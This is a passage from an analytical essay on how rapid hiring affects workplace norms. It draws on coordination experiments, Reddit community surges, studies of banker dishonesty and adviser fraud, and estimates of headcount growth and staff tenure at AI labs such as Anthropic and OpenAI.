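| Grew from two, and entrants did not know it | 1, 1, 1 |

By the end, newcomers outnumbered the founders ten to two. Even so, three of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history reached 12 players with everyone picking 7. The three groups whose newcomers didn't know the history had all fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. Newcomers arrived in similar numbers and at a similar pace in both kinds of group, so what they knew seems to have made the difference.

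The evidence is only suggestive. If each session counts as one observation, which seems right when 12 people influence each other, the differences between the groups with history and the other two kinds fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Slow growth also failed quite often, and 24 of the 34 drops in the lowest number coincided with someone joining.

In one of the groups that failed, players seemed to decide that the lowest number would drop by one whenever somebody joined, and several began to lower their own choices in advance. Veterans at a firm could do the same. If they expect each hiring wave to lower standards and stop defending them, the standards will fall even if the recruits would have kept them.

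Weber also reports four sessions in which a participant acted as manager and decided when to add people. All four managers first grew their groups too quickly, and the standard fell. Two then started again, grew more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest numbers were 6 and 7. Four sessions are very few, but none of the managers saw the danger beforehand. The two who recovered could also start over with a small group, which a firm can't do without dismissing people.

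Another way to build a large group is to let small ones merge. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, allowed players of a weak-link game to leave or merge groups, and made larger groups more rewarding. Most communities formed large groups that cooperated fully. Small groups seemed to establish a norm of maximum effort and not panicking when somebody slipped, and people who doubted it at first eventually followed it.

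Replacing members can hurt a group even when its size stays the same. McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, had 192 students play a similar game in groups of four. After ten rounds, they swapped two members of some groups for two from another group. Players whose group stayed together then chose 6.85 on average. Those in groups with newcomers averaged 5.86 if neither side knew how the other had played before, 6.13 if only one side knew, and 6.38 if both did.

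The researchers conclude that the information helps only if both sides have it. That goes a little too far, because the difference between 6.38 and 6.13 could easily be due to chance. Still, the results fit Weber's. Telling recruits about the launches that people stopped may not be enough. Veterans may also need to know that the recruits have heard about those launches, or they will go on expecting the worst.

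The swap also affected trust among the players who remained. In groups that had done badly before the change, they expected less from each other than from the newcomers. So recruits may end an already weak norm without opposing it, because their arrival makes veterans wonder whether the other veterans ever believed in it.

### When a group takes up a newcomer's idea

Newcomers in the coordination games can only follow the norm or not, but real recruits can also argue for changing it, and sometimes one recruit is enough. Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine tested when this happens, using three-person teams that monitored aircraft on a simulated radar system. They let some teams choose their own strategy and assigned one to the others. After a first shift, they told each team that it had succeeded or failed, then replaced one member with a confederate who proposed a different strategy.

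The newcomer had more influence when the team had been told it had failed, and when the team hadn't chosen its own strategy. People who have chosen a way of working have presumably already persuaded themselves of its merits. This may explain part of the difference between founders and later recruits at a growing firm. If a new colleague suggests dropping a norm about launches, the founders who worked it out together, perhaps after an argument, have more of a stake in keeping it than someone who joined in the fourth year and was taught it.

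Aimée Kane, Linda Argote and John Levine found that groups more often adopted a routine brought by someone from another group if it was better than their own and if they saw the newcomer as belonging to the same larger group. A shared identity seems to make people more willing to judge an idea on its merits.

These results imply that firms will listen to cautious newcomers in some situations and impatient ones in others. After an accident, a firm is likely to listen to a recruit who says that her last employer would have stopped the launch, whereas after a rival releases a similar product first, it is likely to listen to one whose last employer never waited. The second situation may be more common. People can also see that a routine is faster more easily than they can see that it is safer, so "visibly better" will often mean faster.

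*When nonstandard meets standard* cites a review by Floor Rink and colleagues of five decades of research. The review found that groups seldom use what newcomers know, although a newcomer's arrival can profoundly affect how a group works and can make it more creative.

A recent experiment gives an idea of how much teams miss when a newcomer has the information they need. Silicon Canals reports that Sydney Phlegar and colleagues (2026) had 370 teams of three choose one of four applicants for a job as a pilot. One member of each team had information that the others needed, and 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant when that member was an original one, compared with 15% when it was the newcomer. Random choice would be right 25% of the time, so the information that everyone shared was presumably misleading. The original members seem to have started only about five minutes before the newcomer.

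This resistance protects a good norm from a recruit who wants to abandon it, but it protects a bad norm just as well.

### The surge on Usenet and the surges on Reddit

A well-known example of newcomers overwhelming veterans comes from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Every September, new university students got access and annoyed the regulars by breaking the groups' customs, but eventually they learned the customs or left. Then the internet provider America Online connected its customers, and newcomers never stopped arriving. According to Motherboard's *It's September Forever*, a user named Dave Fischer wrote that 1993 would be remembered for "the September that never ended," and people have since called any such influx an Eternal September.

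The story is consistent with the arithmetic of hiring, in which continuous growth does more damage than a single burst. But it comes mostly from the veterans themselves, and even the date America Online connected is uncertain. Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017), in *Better When It Was Smaller*, give September 1993, while Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, give 1994.

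Kiene and colleagues studied a community that coped much better. NoSleep is a Reddit forum where people post horror stories, and its strictest norm is that everyone must treat the stories as true. Even complimenting an author on a "nice story" breaks the rules. The forum had about 240,000 subscribers in May 2014, when Reddit began subscribing every new user automatically, and that number doubled in less than a month. Yet most of the 12 people the researchers interviewed thought the forum had survived without serious harm.

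The interviewees gave much of the credit to the moderators. There were only about a dozen when the surge began, but they could delete comments and ban users. They discussed difficult cases and drafted announcements in a private forum, so that newcomers got the same answer from all of them. They also recruited more moderators as the community grew.

Ordinary members also did much of the enforcement. Reddit hides comments that enough users vote down, so members could hide a comment that broke the norm without arguing about it. This punished the offender and probably also kept later arrivals from seeing the violation, so the newcomers, though numerous, had little chance to learn bad habits from each other.

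Software made the rules easier to enforce. One program detected obvious violations, users saw a reminder of the rules in the comment box before they wrote, and a limit of one story a day kept any single user from flooding the forum. Authors who broke a rule by mistake could correct their story and repost it.

When the moderators tightened the rules because of the newcomers, for example by banning stories about demons or vampires, they annoyed established writers who had managed well without such a rule. One of them told the researchers that he now contributed less. A firm that replaces a norm with detailed procedure may also lose veterans, who are best able to teach the norm.

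The researchers found only one former member to interview, so the people the surge drove away are largely missing from their account. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing over 45 million comments from ten Reddit communities, including NoSleep, that went through the same kind of surge. The average score users gave comments dipped for a few months and then rose above its old level. Complaints about poor posts became slightly rarer, and the topics didn't become more like those on the rest of Reddit. Scores were higher in months when moderators deleted a lot.

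In *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, Kiene and Hill welcome Lin and colleagues' results as a sign that their own findings apply more widely. The results are good evidence that surges don't usually wreck a community, but weaker evidence that norms survive them. Lin and colleagues couldn't tell whether votes came from veterans or newcomers. If newcomers had replaced the old norm with one they preferred and then voted for each other's comments, scores would also have recovered. Scores rose steadily in a comparison community that had no such surge, so part of the recovery may reflect a general trend on Reddit. Stable topics wouldn't show that norms survived either, because a forum's manners can change completely while its topics stay the same.

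Subscriber numbers also exaggerate the surge, because many people whom Reddit subscribed automatically never wrote anything. The number of people commenting on NoSleep jumped at first but grew by only 8% over the following year. Almost every recruit at a firm, by contrast, takes part in the work.

### What newcomers need besides numbers

On Reddit, a few veterans who could delete posts and ban users preserved their norms despite a crowd of newcomers. In the naming experiment, the majority had no such power, and a quarter of the group was enough to replace the established name. The majority couldn't explain the old name, expel the people who refused to use it or identify them. The ability to enforce norms probably matters more than the ratio of newcomers to veterans, at least while the enforcers have time to use it.

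Firms can enforce norms more strongly than any forum can, because managers decide who gets promoted and who has to leave, and their staff depend on them for a living. This should make a norm much harder to overturn from below than the naming experiment suggests. However, a manager can't make a launched product disappear the way NoSleep members could make a comment disappear, so everyone will see that the launch went ahead. Pay may also work against the norm. Weber's players all earned the most when everyone kept the highest standard, but a firm that gives bonuses for launching on time pays people to adopt the impatient newcomers' view.

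Newcomers can also gain the power to enforce norms. A firm that doubles in size every year needs about twice as many managers each year, so it will have to hire some of them from outside and promote others who joined only recently. If the person who decides whether to delay a launch joined eight months ago, newcomers don't have to overcome the veterans' power to enforce the old norm, because one of them already holds that power.

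Newcomers also need contact with the people whose behavior they might change. Anyone in the naming experiment could meet anyone else, which is not true of firms. After its first year, the doubling firm has 200 people in 25 teams of eight. Suppose 50 of its 110 newcomers think a doubt is no reason to delay a launch. If the firm spreads them evenly, each team has two, or exactly a quarter of its members. If it puts 48 of them into six new teams, they will set the norm there without having to persuade anybody, while most of the other 19 teams will have none. Spreading them out makes sense if veterans can correct them but is otherwise risky. Concentrating them is most dangerous if their teams decide about launches.

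The 25% figure shouldn't guide either choice. It comes from strangers who spent a short time naming faces, had no history together and could lose only a little money. The weak-link games share most of these limits, and their players couldn't talk to each other, whereas a recruit can ask a colleague what happened last time. The finding about history seems more likely to apply to firms, since entrants to any group have a clearer idea of what to expect when they know what it has done. But nobody has run these experiments on a firm's actual norms over several years of hiring.

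Finally, the newcomers have to agree with each other and know that they do. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a theory in which pressure to conform keeps a norm in place until the number of people who abandon it passes a threshold. Fifty recruits who each privately think the firm is too cautious may keep quiet because each assumes the others approve. A hundred recruits who each have a different idea about launches won't displace the veterans' norm either, because it is still the only one that many people share. Recruits are much more likely to agree from the first day if many of them learned their habits at the same former employer.

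## What recruits carry over from former employers

Recruits bring skills from their last job, such as how to read a test result, and also assumptions about what gets rewarded. Suppose an engineer spent six years at a company that promoted people who launched on schedule and sidelined those who caused delays. Nobody at her next firm has to tell her to keep a half-formed doubt to herself. She may think of this as part of being a competent engineer rather than as a rule.

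*Unpacking Prior Experience* (Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard, 2008) describes two ways people acquire such habits. They absorb the norms of an occupation, industry or employer until they take them for granted, and they repeat tasks until they form "scripts," sequences of actions they can carry out without thinking. Scripts cause the most trouble when a new job only looks like the old one, because the resemblance prompts the old response.

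For example, claims adjusters at large insurers commonly negotiate with customers over payments. At an insurer that charges more and competes on service, haggling is a mistake, but an experienced adjuster may see it as part of the job. A manager at one such insurer described how a recruit from a competitor handled a customer's complaint about a late appraiser. The recruit gave the customer the appraiser's phone number, but the manager thought he should have called the appraiser himself.

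### How experience helps and hinders

Dokko and her co-authors studied that insurer's call centers, using records on 771 applicants, including 197 it had hired. The insurer had different people rate employees' skills and their overall performance. Employees with more experience in the same occupation had better skills, and those with better skills performed better. But among people with equal skill ratings, those with more experience performed worse. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so experience had no significant overall relationship with performance.

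Besides old habits, differences in learning speed could explain the penalty for experience. If one person needed ten years to reach a skill rating and another needed two, the second probably learns faster, which could improve her performance. However, the penalty was smaller among employees whose supervisors rated them as adaptable, and among those who felt they fitted the insurer's culture. Experience in other occupations carried no significant penalty. One would expect these results if habits from similar jobs were the problem.

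The researchers expected the penalty to shrink with time at the insurer, but it didn't. The skill advantage did shrink, and earlier experience made almost no difference to the skill of long-serving employees. With only 197 employees, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in the penalty. Still, the result casts some doubt on the earlier illustrative equation, in which every recruit closes 63% of the gap in a year. Performance ratings also aren't a measure of norms, although this insurer's definition of good performance included how employees should treat customers.

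### Law firms and their parents

When people leave a company to start a new one, no veterans are there to correct the habits they bring. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced 513 law firms in Silicon Valley between 1946 and 1996. At 137 of them, at least one founder had recently worked at another firm in the area. Phillips calls that earlier firm the new firm's parent.

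Firms founded by former name partners, the senior lawyers whose names a firm carries, resembled their parent firms more closely than firms founded by lower-ranking lawyers did, both in the kinds of law they practiced and in the number of junior lawyers per partner. Firms with a local parent were less likely to fail in their first six years than firms whose founders had no local experience. But if the parent had failed around the time of the founding, the new firm's failure rate was about twice that of other firms with parents.

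Phillips concludes that founders take bad routines with them as well as good ones. Founders who left a failing firm may also have started with few clients or little money, which would have the same effect as bad routines. His data came from a directory, so they show how firms were organized but not how their lawyers expected each other to behave.

Lower-ranking founders seemed to benefit from having worked at a large firm, but former name partners did not. Phillips argues that senior people are the most invested in their old firm's routines, which may not suit a small firm. A growing firm that hires an executive from a much larger company may have the same problem, and the executive can require others to adopt those routines.

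### Are bankers less honest at work?

Many people think finance teaches bad habits. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, tested this with 128 employees of a large international bank and 80 from other banks. They randomly chose some to answer questions about their jobs, such as how long they had worked in banking, and asked the rest about their leisure time. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing before each toss which side could earn them $20.

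Nobody could tell whether a particular person lied, but honest people should win about half their coin tosses. At the large bank, employees who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, and those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2%. If the coins were fair, the group asked about work reported about one in six losing tosses as wins.

In *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal told Scientific American that the key question was whether banking makes people dishonest or dishonest people choose banking. The experiment is good evidence against the second explanation, because the bankers who thought about leisure were honest on average.

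Cohn and his co-authors also tested 133 people from other industries, and thinking about work made no difference to them. They reported winning 57.8% of their tosses overall, almost the same as the bankers who were thinking about work. Those bankers were therefore less honest than colleagues who weren't thinking about work, but about as honest as the people from other industries.

It is also unclear whether a norm caused the change. In *Many faces of bankers' identity*, Vranka and Houdek (2015) describe the conclusion that banking culture undermines honesty as bold. Questions about working at a bank may make people think of money or of the public's low opinion of bankers, and either could affect what they report.

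Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 768 employees of two commercial banks. The table compares the share of tosses that bankers reported winning in the two studies.

| Bank | Asked about leisure | Asked about work |
|---|---|---|
| Large international bank (Cohn and colleagues) | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Asia-Pacific commercial bank (Rahwan and colleagues) | 53.0% | 54.0% |
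| Middle Eastern commercial bank (Rahwan and colleagues) | 54.9% | 56.9% |

The differences at the two commercial banks were not statistically significant. At the Asia-Pacific bank, both groups reported more wins than chance would explain, so some people there cheated whether or not they had been thinking about work.

The second study doesn't show that the first was wrong. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only the two commercial banks agreed to take part. By then the first study had been widely publicized, so a bank with doubts about its own culture had good reason to refuse. In *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, Ritter (2019) reports that Cohn and his colleagues made a similar point. The large bank in their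 study had also been involved in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices.

The most reasonable conclusion is that some banks may have a culture that encourages dishonesty and others don't. An employer therefore can't learn much about an applicant's honesty from her having worked at a bank.

For the launch example, caution matters more than honesty about coin tosses. In a separate paper, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal report that bank employees who had been thinking about their profession took significantly less risk in an investment task with real money at stake. This result goes against the stereotype of the reckless banker, though risking one's own money is different from launching a product that might harm other people.

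### How misconduct spreads between advisers

After the investment industry expelled Stratton Oakmont, a firm with a reputation for fraud, many of its advisers found jobs at other firms, and some of their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015, *Is Fraud Contagious?*). The recruits seem to have spread their old firm's habits, but the firms willing to hire them may already have had low standards.

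In the version they published in 2018, Dimmock and colleagues studied mergers between advisory firms to separate influence from this kind of matching. When two firms with many branches merge, some advisers get new coworkers with a record of misconduct, while advisers at other branches of the same firm don't. Comparing the branches rules out explanations that apply to the whole firm, such as a change of management. In an interview for the University of Kentucky's *Gatton prof finds financial fraud can be contagious*, Gerken said that researchers usually find it hard to tell contagion from "birds of a feather."

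Dimmock and Gerken summarized the results for managers in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (2018). They counted a customer complaint as misconduct if the adviser paid at least $10,000 to settle it or lost in arbitration. Advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they encountered a new coworker with a history of it. The researchers estimate that each case leads to an average of 0.59 more cases through peer influence.

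The 37% increase is relative, so the added risk for any one adviser is small. If 1% of advisers would otherwise have committed misconduct over some period, 1.37% would do so after meeting such a coworker. Besides coworkers, *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) lists advisers' own characteristics and the firms they work for as main factors.

Dimmock and Gerken argue in the same article that people seem to learn bad behavior from coworkers more easily than good behavior. If that were true of norms in general, mixing recruits with veterans would lower a firm's average adherence rather than leave it unchanged, as in the earlier model of equal influence. But fraud may spread more easily than a habit of ignoring doubts, because fraud earns an adviser money and is easy to hide, while colleagues can see the habit and object to it.

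### People who leave finance or technology

Nearly all of the people in these studies still worked in finance, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave in another field. The advisers in the merger study kept selling investments to clients after they met their new coworkers. Someone who leaves a bank to write software also leaves behind its bonuses, its managers and most of the people who shared its norms.

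Rahwan and colleagues have a little direct evidence from 38 former bankers in their Asia-Pacific sample of other professionals. Those who answered questions about their work reported more wins than those who answered questions about leisure, which might mean that banking norms outlast a banking career. But only 16 people answered the work questions, and the researchers consider the sample too small for firm conclusions. Those questions were also about professional life in general, so they may not have brought banking to mind.

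In the insurance study, experience in other occupations carried no significant penalty, so former bankers may bring fewer habits than people who move between similar jobs. A trader who becomes an engineer has to learn a new job and may notice that she doesn't know its customs, whereas an engineer who has launched products for ten years already has a way of doing it and may not notice that her new colleagues do it differently. If this applies to AI labs, habits from technology companies should affect their launches more than habits from finance.

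None of these studies followed people who left large technology companies. The banking experiment comes closest. According to the Star Tribune's *What is it with bankers?*, its comparison group of 133 included information technology workers, and questions about work did not affect the group's honesty. But technology workers were only part of that group, and lying about a coin toss has little to do with launching a product despite a doubt. Technology companies plausibly teach people to launch first and fix problems later, but the banking studies are a good reason not to infer a norm from an industry's reputation.

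### Who moves and who gets hired

Researchers couldn't assume that people who leave a large company are typical of its staff, even if they knew its norms precisely. In a 1987 article, *The People Make the Place*, Schneider set out his account of why firms become more uniform, now known as the attraction-selection-attrition model. It implies that people who change jobs have been filtered twice. They left because they didn't fit well enough at the old employer or liked the new one better, and the new employer then chose them over other applicants.

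Suppose 30% of the engineers at a large company are cautious enough to stop a launch over a half-formed doubt. If they are three times as likely as their colleagues to apply to a firm known for caution, they make up 56% of its applicants from that company. If the firm then hires cautious applicants at twice the rate of others, they make up 72% of its recruits from there. A firm's recruits can therefore be mostly cautious even when most engineers at their former company are not.

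The filters can also work in the other direction. If the hiring firm is known mainly for high pay and rapid progress, the cautious engineers may be only half as likely to apply as their colleagues. They would then make up 18% of the applicants, and the same share of the recruits if interviewers ignored how cautious applicants were. A firm's reputation probably changes as it grows, so recruits who come from the same former employer five years apart may be quite different. The first few may have taken a pay cut because they believed in the firm's purpose, while later recruits may have accepted the best offer.

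Why people left also matters. When an employer closes or dismisses a whole department, the staff who lose their jobs are more typical of its workforce than people who quit because they disliked how it did things.

Jennifer Chatman's 1991 study of new auditors at eight large American accounting firms gives some evidence that how well recruits fit a firm when they are hired has lasting effects. The 171 recruits sorted a set of statements about values by how much they wanted each in an employer. Experienced staff sorted the same statements by how well each described their firm. Chatman measured "person-organization fit" by how closely the two rankings agreed.

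Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted to it more quickly. Those who were socialized most intensively, including through time with a mentor and company social events, came to fit it better. Recruits with a closer match were also more satisfied and stayed longer. The firms therefore seem to have relied on both selection and teaching, which suggests that a fast-growing firm could choose recruits more carefully to make up for some of the teaching it can't provide.

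Screening applicants for the norms they bring from former employers is hard. Chatman's recruits were in entry-level jobs, so most had few habits from an earlier employer to unlearn. Overall fit can also hide an important disagreement. An applicant may share a firm's liking for teamwork, precision and hard work and still think that only a proven fault justifies delaying a launch. To find this out, an interviewer would have to ask what she did the last time she had doubts about a launch, and know which answers should cause concern. At a firm that doubles every year, the interviewer may have joined only a few months ago and may prefer the answer her own former colleagues would have given.

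### One source or many

A firm that hires 50 people from one company faces a greater challenge to its norms than a firm that hires 50 people from ten companies, even if the recruits are equally cautious on average. The first group contains 1,225 pairs of recruits who share a former employer, while a group with five recruits from each of ten companies contains only 100. If someone in the first group suggests launching despite an odd test result, the others are likely to recognize the suggestion and confirm that it usually worked out. Recruits from ten companies are more likely to describe several ways of handling the result, which makes the firm's own way an obvious compromise.

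Shared habits make it easier for recruits to reach a critical mass. Some of them may also have worked together before and trust each other more than they trust the veterans. This is especially likely when a senior person moves because, as Phillips notes, senior people are more likely to take junior colleagues with them. The new group then arrives with its own hierarchy, and its members can keep looking to the same person for approval.

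Referrals can make the concentration worse. At the insurer in Dokko and colleagues' study, 60% of the employees had come through a referral. People often recommend former colleagues, so a company that supplied many of last year's recruits tends to supply many of this year's. If the recruits also conduct interviews, they may favor applicants whose habits resemble their own.

Hiring from one source is also riskier, as the earlier illustrative equation shows. At the firm that doubles every year and loses 10% of its staff, with s at 1, a change of 0.2 in recruits' average adherence (h) moves the firm's eventual average by about 0.09. Suppose companies typically differ from the industry average by 0.2 in either direction, and recruits are typical of the companies they come from. A firm that hires from only one company will typically end up about 0.09 above or below the average it would have reached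 with recruits at the industry average. If it hires equally from ten unrelated companies, their differences mostly cancel out, and the typical deviation falls to about 0.03.

Hiring heavily from one employer is risky, but it can strengthen a firm's norms. If people at that employer, perhaps in aviation, routinely stop work over a doubt, the recruits could strengthen the firm's own norm of doing so faster than its veterans could by teaching. Concentrated hiring harms a norm only if the former employer's habits are worse than the firm's own.

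Hiring from many places also has drawbacks. In Phillips's study, law firms whose founders came from more than one parent firm failed more often than those with a single parent. He had expected this because the founders would have to reconcile different ideas about how to run a firm. But only 19 firms had several parents, and the result was not statistically significant at the usual level. The firms were also new and had no norms of their own yet. An established firm can ask recruits from ten companies to adopt its way of working, but a new team with no veterans has to choose among ten ways of working and may spend months arguing about it.

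The fraud at Stratton Oakmont spread even though its advisers had scattered to different firms. An adviser can learn from one colleague how to cheat a client, and then do it without anyone else's help or approval. A recruit who leaves an odd result out of her test report can pass on that habit in the same way. But a recruit who says in a meeting that the team should ignore the odd result needs the others to go along with her. They are much more likely to do so if several of them used to work where she did.

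## How fast AI labs have grown and where their staff came from

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grew eightfold in less than two and a half years. Both grew faster than the example firm that doubles every year, so newcomers probably made up a larger share of their staff.

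### Headcounts since 2023

The 2023 figures come from The Information, a technology news site that also covered Cohere, a smaller developer of language models. Anthropic's later figures come from its IPO prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Reflections on OpenAI*, a July 2025 essay by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year.

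| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 | 150 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 | 275 |
| May 2024 | – | just over 1,000 | – |
| End of 2024 | 940 | – | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | more than 3,000 | – |
| September 2026 | 5,300 | – | – |

Anthropic more than tripled in 2023 and again in 2024, and has since grown about 2.7-fold a year. OpenAI grew about 2.4-fold a year between February 2023 and mid-2025. Cohere didn't quite double in 2023.

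OpenAI's size since mid-2025 is harder to establish. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from company accounts that the British subsidiary averaged 110 employees in 2025, but that figure is little help in estimating the size of the whole company. Google DeepMind is hard to compare with either lab because it belongs to Google, so someone who transfers there from another part of the company may be new to the lab after ten years at Google.

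According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. The figure of 940 for the end of that year fits his account. But the company then grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, so the slowdown was either short or slight.

Some published figures for Anthropic are much lower. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, published in Fortune on 19 October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the company had more than 3,500 employees. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, by the same writer in Fortune that month, also used 3,500. The number was likely out of date. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a filing date of 26 October, a week after the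 first article, so journalists probably had only an older figure.

Anthropic "has tripled in size in the last year," according to a study of its workforce quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). If it tripled at a steady pace up to September 2026, it had about 1,770 employees in September 2025 and passed 3,500 around May 2026.

The figure of 3,000 staff is even less reliable, because it appears both in Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* in late 2025 and in *拆解Anthropic*, published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 in June 2026. A company growing this fast can't have been the same size on both dates. If it tripled steadily, it would have had about 2,100 staff in December 2025 and 3,800 in June 2026, so the first figure was probably too high and the second too low.

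### What the growth implies for tenure

Growth of 2.7-fold a year is a continuous growth rate (g) of about 0.99. By the tenure formula, Anthropic's median tenure would be 8.4 months if nobody ever left and 7.6 months if 10% of the staff left each year. If 10% left and the company tripled in size in the latest year, the median would be closer to seven months.

A company that triples in a year and keeps 90% of its staff ends up with 70% newcomers, or 2.3 for every veteran. The firm that doubles has 1.2 newcomers per veteran. The table gives illustrative estimates of how many of Anthropic's staff have been there for more than a year, again assuming that 10% leave each year. The 2025 headcount is inferred from the reported tripling.

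| On the staff by | Headcount then | Still there in September 2026 | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 57 | 1% |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 220 | 4% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 780 | 15% |
| September 2025 | 1,770 | 1,590 | 30% |

About one in seven staff members could tell a recruit from experience how colleagues handled a doubtful test result before 2025. Even if everyone employed in late 2023 had stayed, they would make up less than 6% of the staff.

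The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated median tenure at Anthropic to be slightly longer, at roughly nine months, in a post on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He inferred this from the company's young age and rapid growth, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed a figure.

With 10% of staff leaving each year, a nine-month median would require growth of about 2.3-fold a year, slower than the prospectus implies. But the formula assumes steady hiring, so nine months could be right if Anthropic hired unusually many people in late 2025 or slowed down in the autumn of 2026. The two estimates also use much the same information, so their rough agreement only weakly confirms either. Anthropic could easily settle the question from its payroll records.

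French-Owen's account of OpenAI provides a better check of the simple yearly formula. He wrote that the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there, and that by the end he was among the longest-serving 30% of employees. A company that triples in a year while losing 10% of its original staff should have exactly 30% with at least a year's tenure. His numbers are rounded, but they suggest that the formula works reasonably well for a real lab.

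Kedrosky also pointed to a financial difference between cohorts. Early employees may hold stock from when it was cheap, while recent recruits received theirs at much higher prices. He gave no figures for either group. If he is right, two engineers who do the same job at Anthropic could have very different amounts at stake when a delayed launch threatens the share price. The veteran could find it easier to be patient, though she also has more money to lose. Either way, if a survey found different attitudes to delay in the two cohorts, the cause might be their finances rather than what each had learned about the firm's norms.

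### Who stays

*拆解Anthropic* reports that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 67% at OpenAI. The data cover 2021 to 2023, and the article doesn't name their source. These figures work out to Anthropic losing about 11% of its recruits a year and OpenAI about 18%.

At the speed these companies are growing, the difference in attrition hardly affects the share of newcomers. A company that triples in a year has 70% newcomers if it loses 11% of its staff and 73% if it loses 18%. Attrition has a much larger effect on the small number of long-serving staff. If those rates continued for five years, 57 of every 100 people employed at the start would remain at Anthropic and 37 at OpenAI.

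These retention rates may well not continue. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its 80% rate describes a small group who joined an obscure company, many of them probably because they believed in its purpose. People who joined in 2026 chose one of the most valuable companies in the world. They presumably had more varied reasons for joining and might have more varied reasons for leaving.

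The contrast between the companies is similar among founders, a much smaller group. *拆解Anthropic* counts three of OpenAI's 11 founding members as still at the company. According to the prospectus, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders were due to join the company that will hold just over half of Anthropic's shareholder votes. Seven people can't teach thousands of recruits, but they can still influence norms by choosing whom to promote.

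*拆解Anthropic* also reports that when Meta tried to hire people away from both labs, OpenAI lost dozens of employees. Anthropic refused to raise the pay of employees who had received offers, and lost only two people, both of whom had worked at Meta before. Two departures are far too few to generalize from, but they suggest that ties to a former employer can outlast the move to a lab.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on the day of Kedrosky's post. This may make it harder to keep the longest-serving employees, who are likely to have the most valuable stock and may soon be able to afford to stop working. If a third of the roughly 780 employees from before 2025 left, that group's share of the staff would fall from 15% to 10%, even with no new hires. Stock can also delay departures, since companies usually hand it over in stages. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, staff cost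 an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards.

### Where recruits come from

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish a breakdown of its staff by former employer. French-Owen said a significant number of engineers had moved from Meta to OpenAI. He thought OpenAI resembled early Meta in many ways, with a hugely popular consumer app, unfinished infrastructure and a desire to move very quickly.

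Rapid growth could explain both OpenAI's resemblance to Meta and its hiring of former Meta employees, so the resemblance doesn't show that they brought Meta's norms with them. A company whose app suddenly has hundreds of millions of users will want to move quickly and will struggle with its infrastructure, whoever works there. It will also look for engineers who have handled such growth before, and Meta is an obvious place to find them. French-Owen also found that teams at OpenAI differed a lot in pace, which makes it less likely that any one employer's habits had spread through the whole company.

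Even so, the number of people a lab hires from one company matters. Suppose a fifth of a lab's staff came from the same company. With random assignment to teams of eight, about half of the teams would have at least two members from that company, who could confirm each other's idea of how a launch normally goes. In practice the concentration would be greater, because the recruits would mostly be engineers and some would join former colleagues.

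News coverage concentrates on famous recruits. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists Google Cloud's head of partner programs, ServiceNow's chief marketing officer and a leading AI researcher from Meta. Also in 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google, where he had helped lead work on its Gemini models, to run architecture research at OpenAI, according to 钛媒体's *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (2026).

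Such lists are nearly useless for estimating where the staff as a whole came from. Five people are less than 0.2% of a company of 3,000, and journalists choose them because they are unusual. But senior recruits can influence norms far out of proportion to their number, so a list of executives is better evidence of who will enforce a lab's norms than of what habits most recruits bring.

The evidence on moves between labs is somewhat better. *拆解Anthropic* reports that 8.2 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for every one who moved the other way, and that the ratio with DeepMind was 10.6 to one. These ratios don't show what share of Anthropic's recruits came from either lab. That share is probably small, because Anthropic recently added around 3,500 people in a year and only a few companies have ever trained frontier models.

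Anthropic began as an offshoot of OpenAI. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. They presumably brought some of OpenAI's practices with them, like the Silicon Valley lawyers who founded firms that resembled their former ones. But they left partly because they wanted to do things differently, so they may have deliberately dropped other practices.

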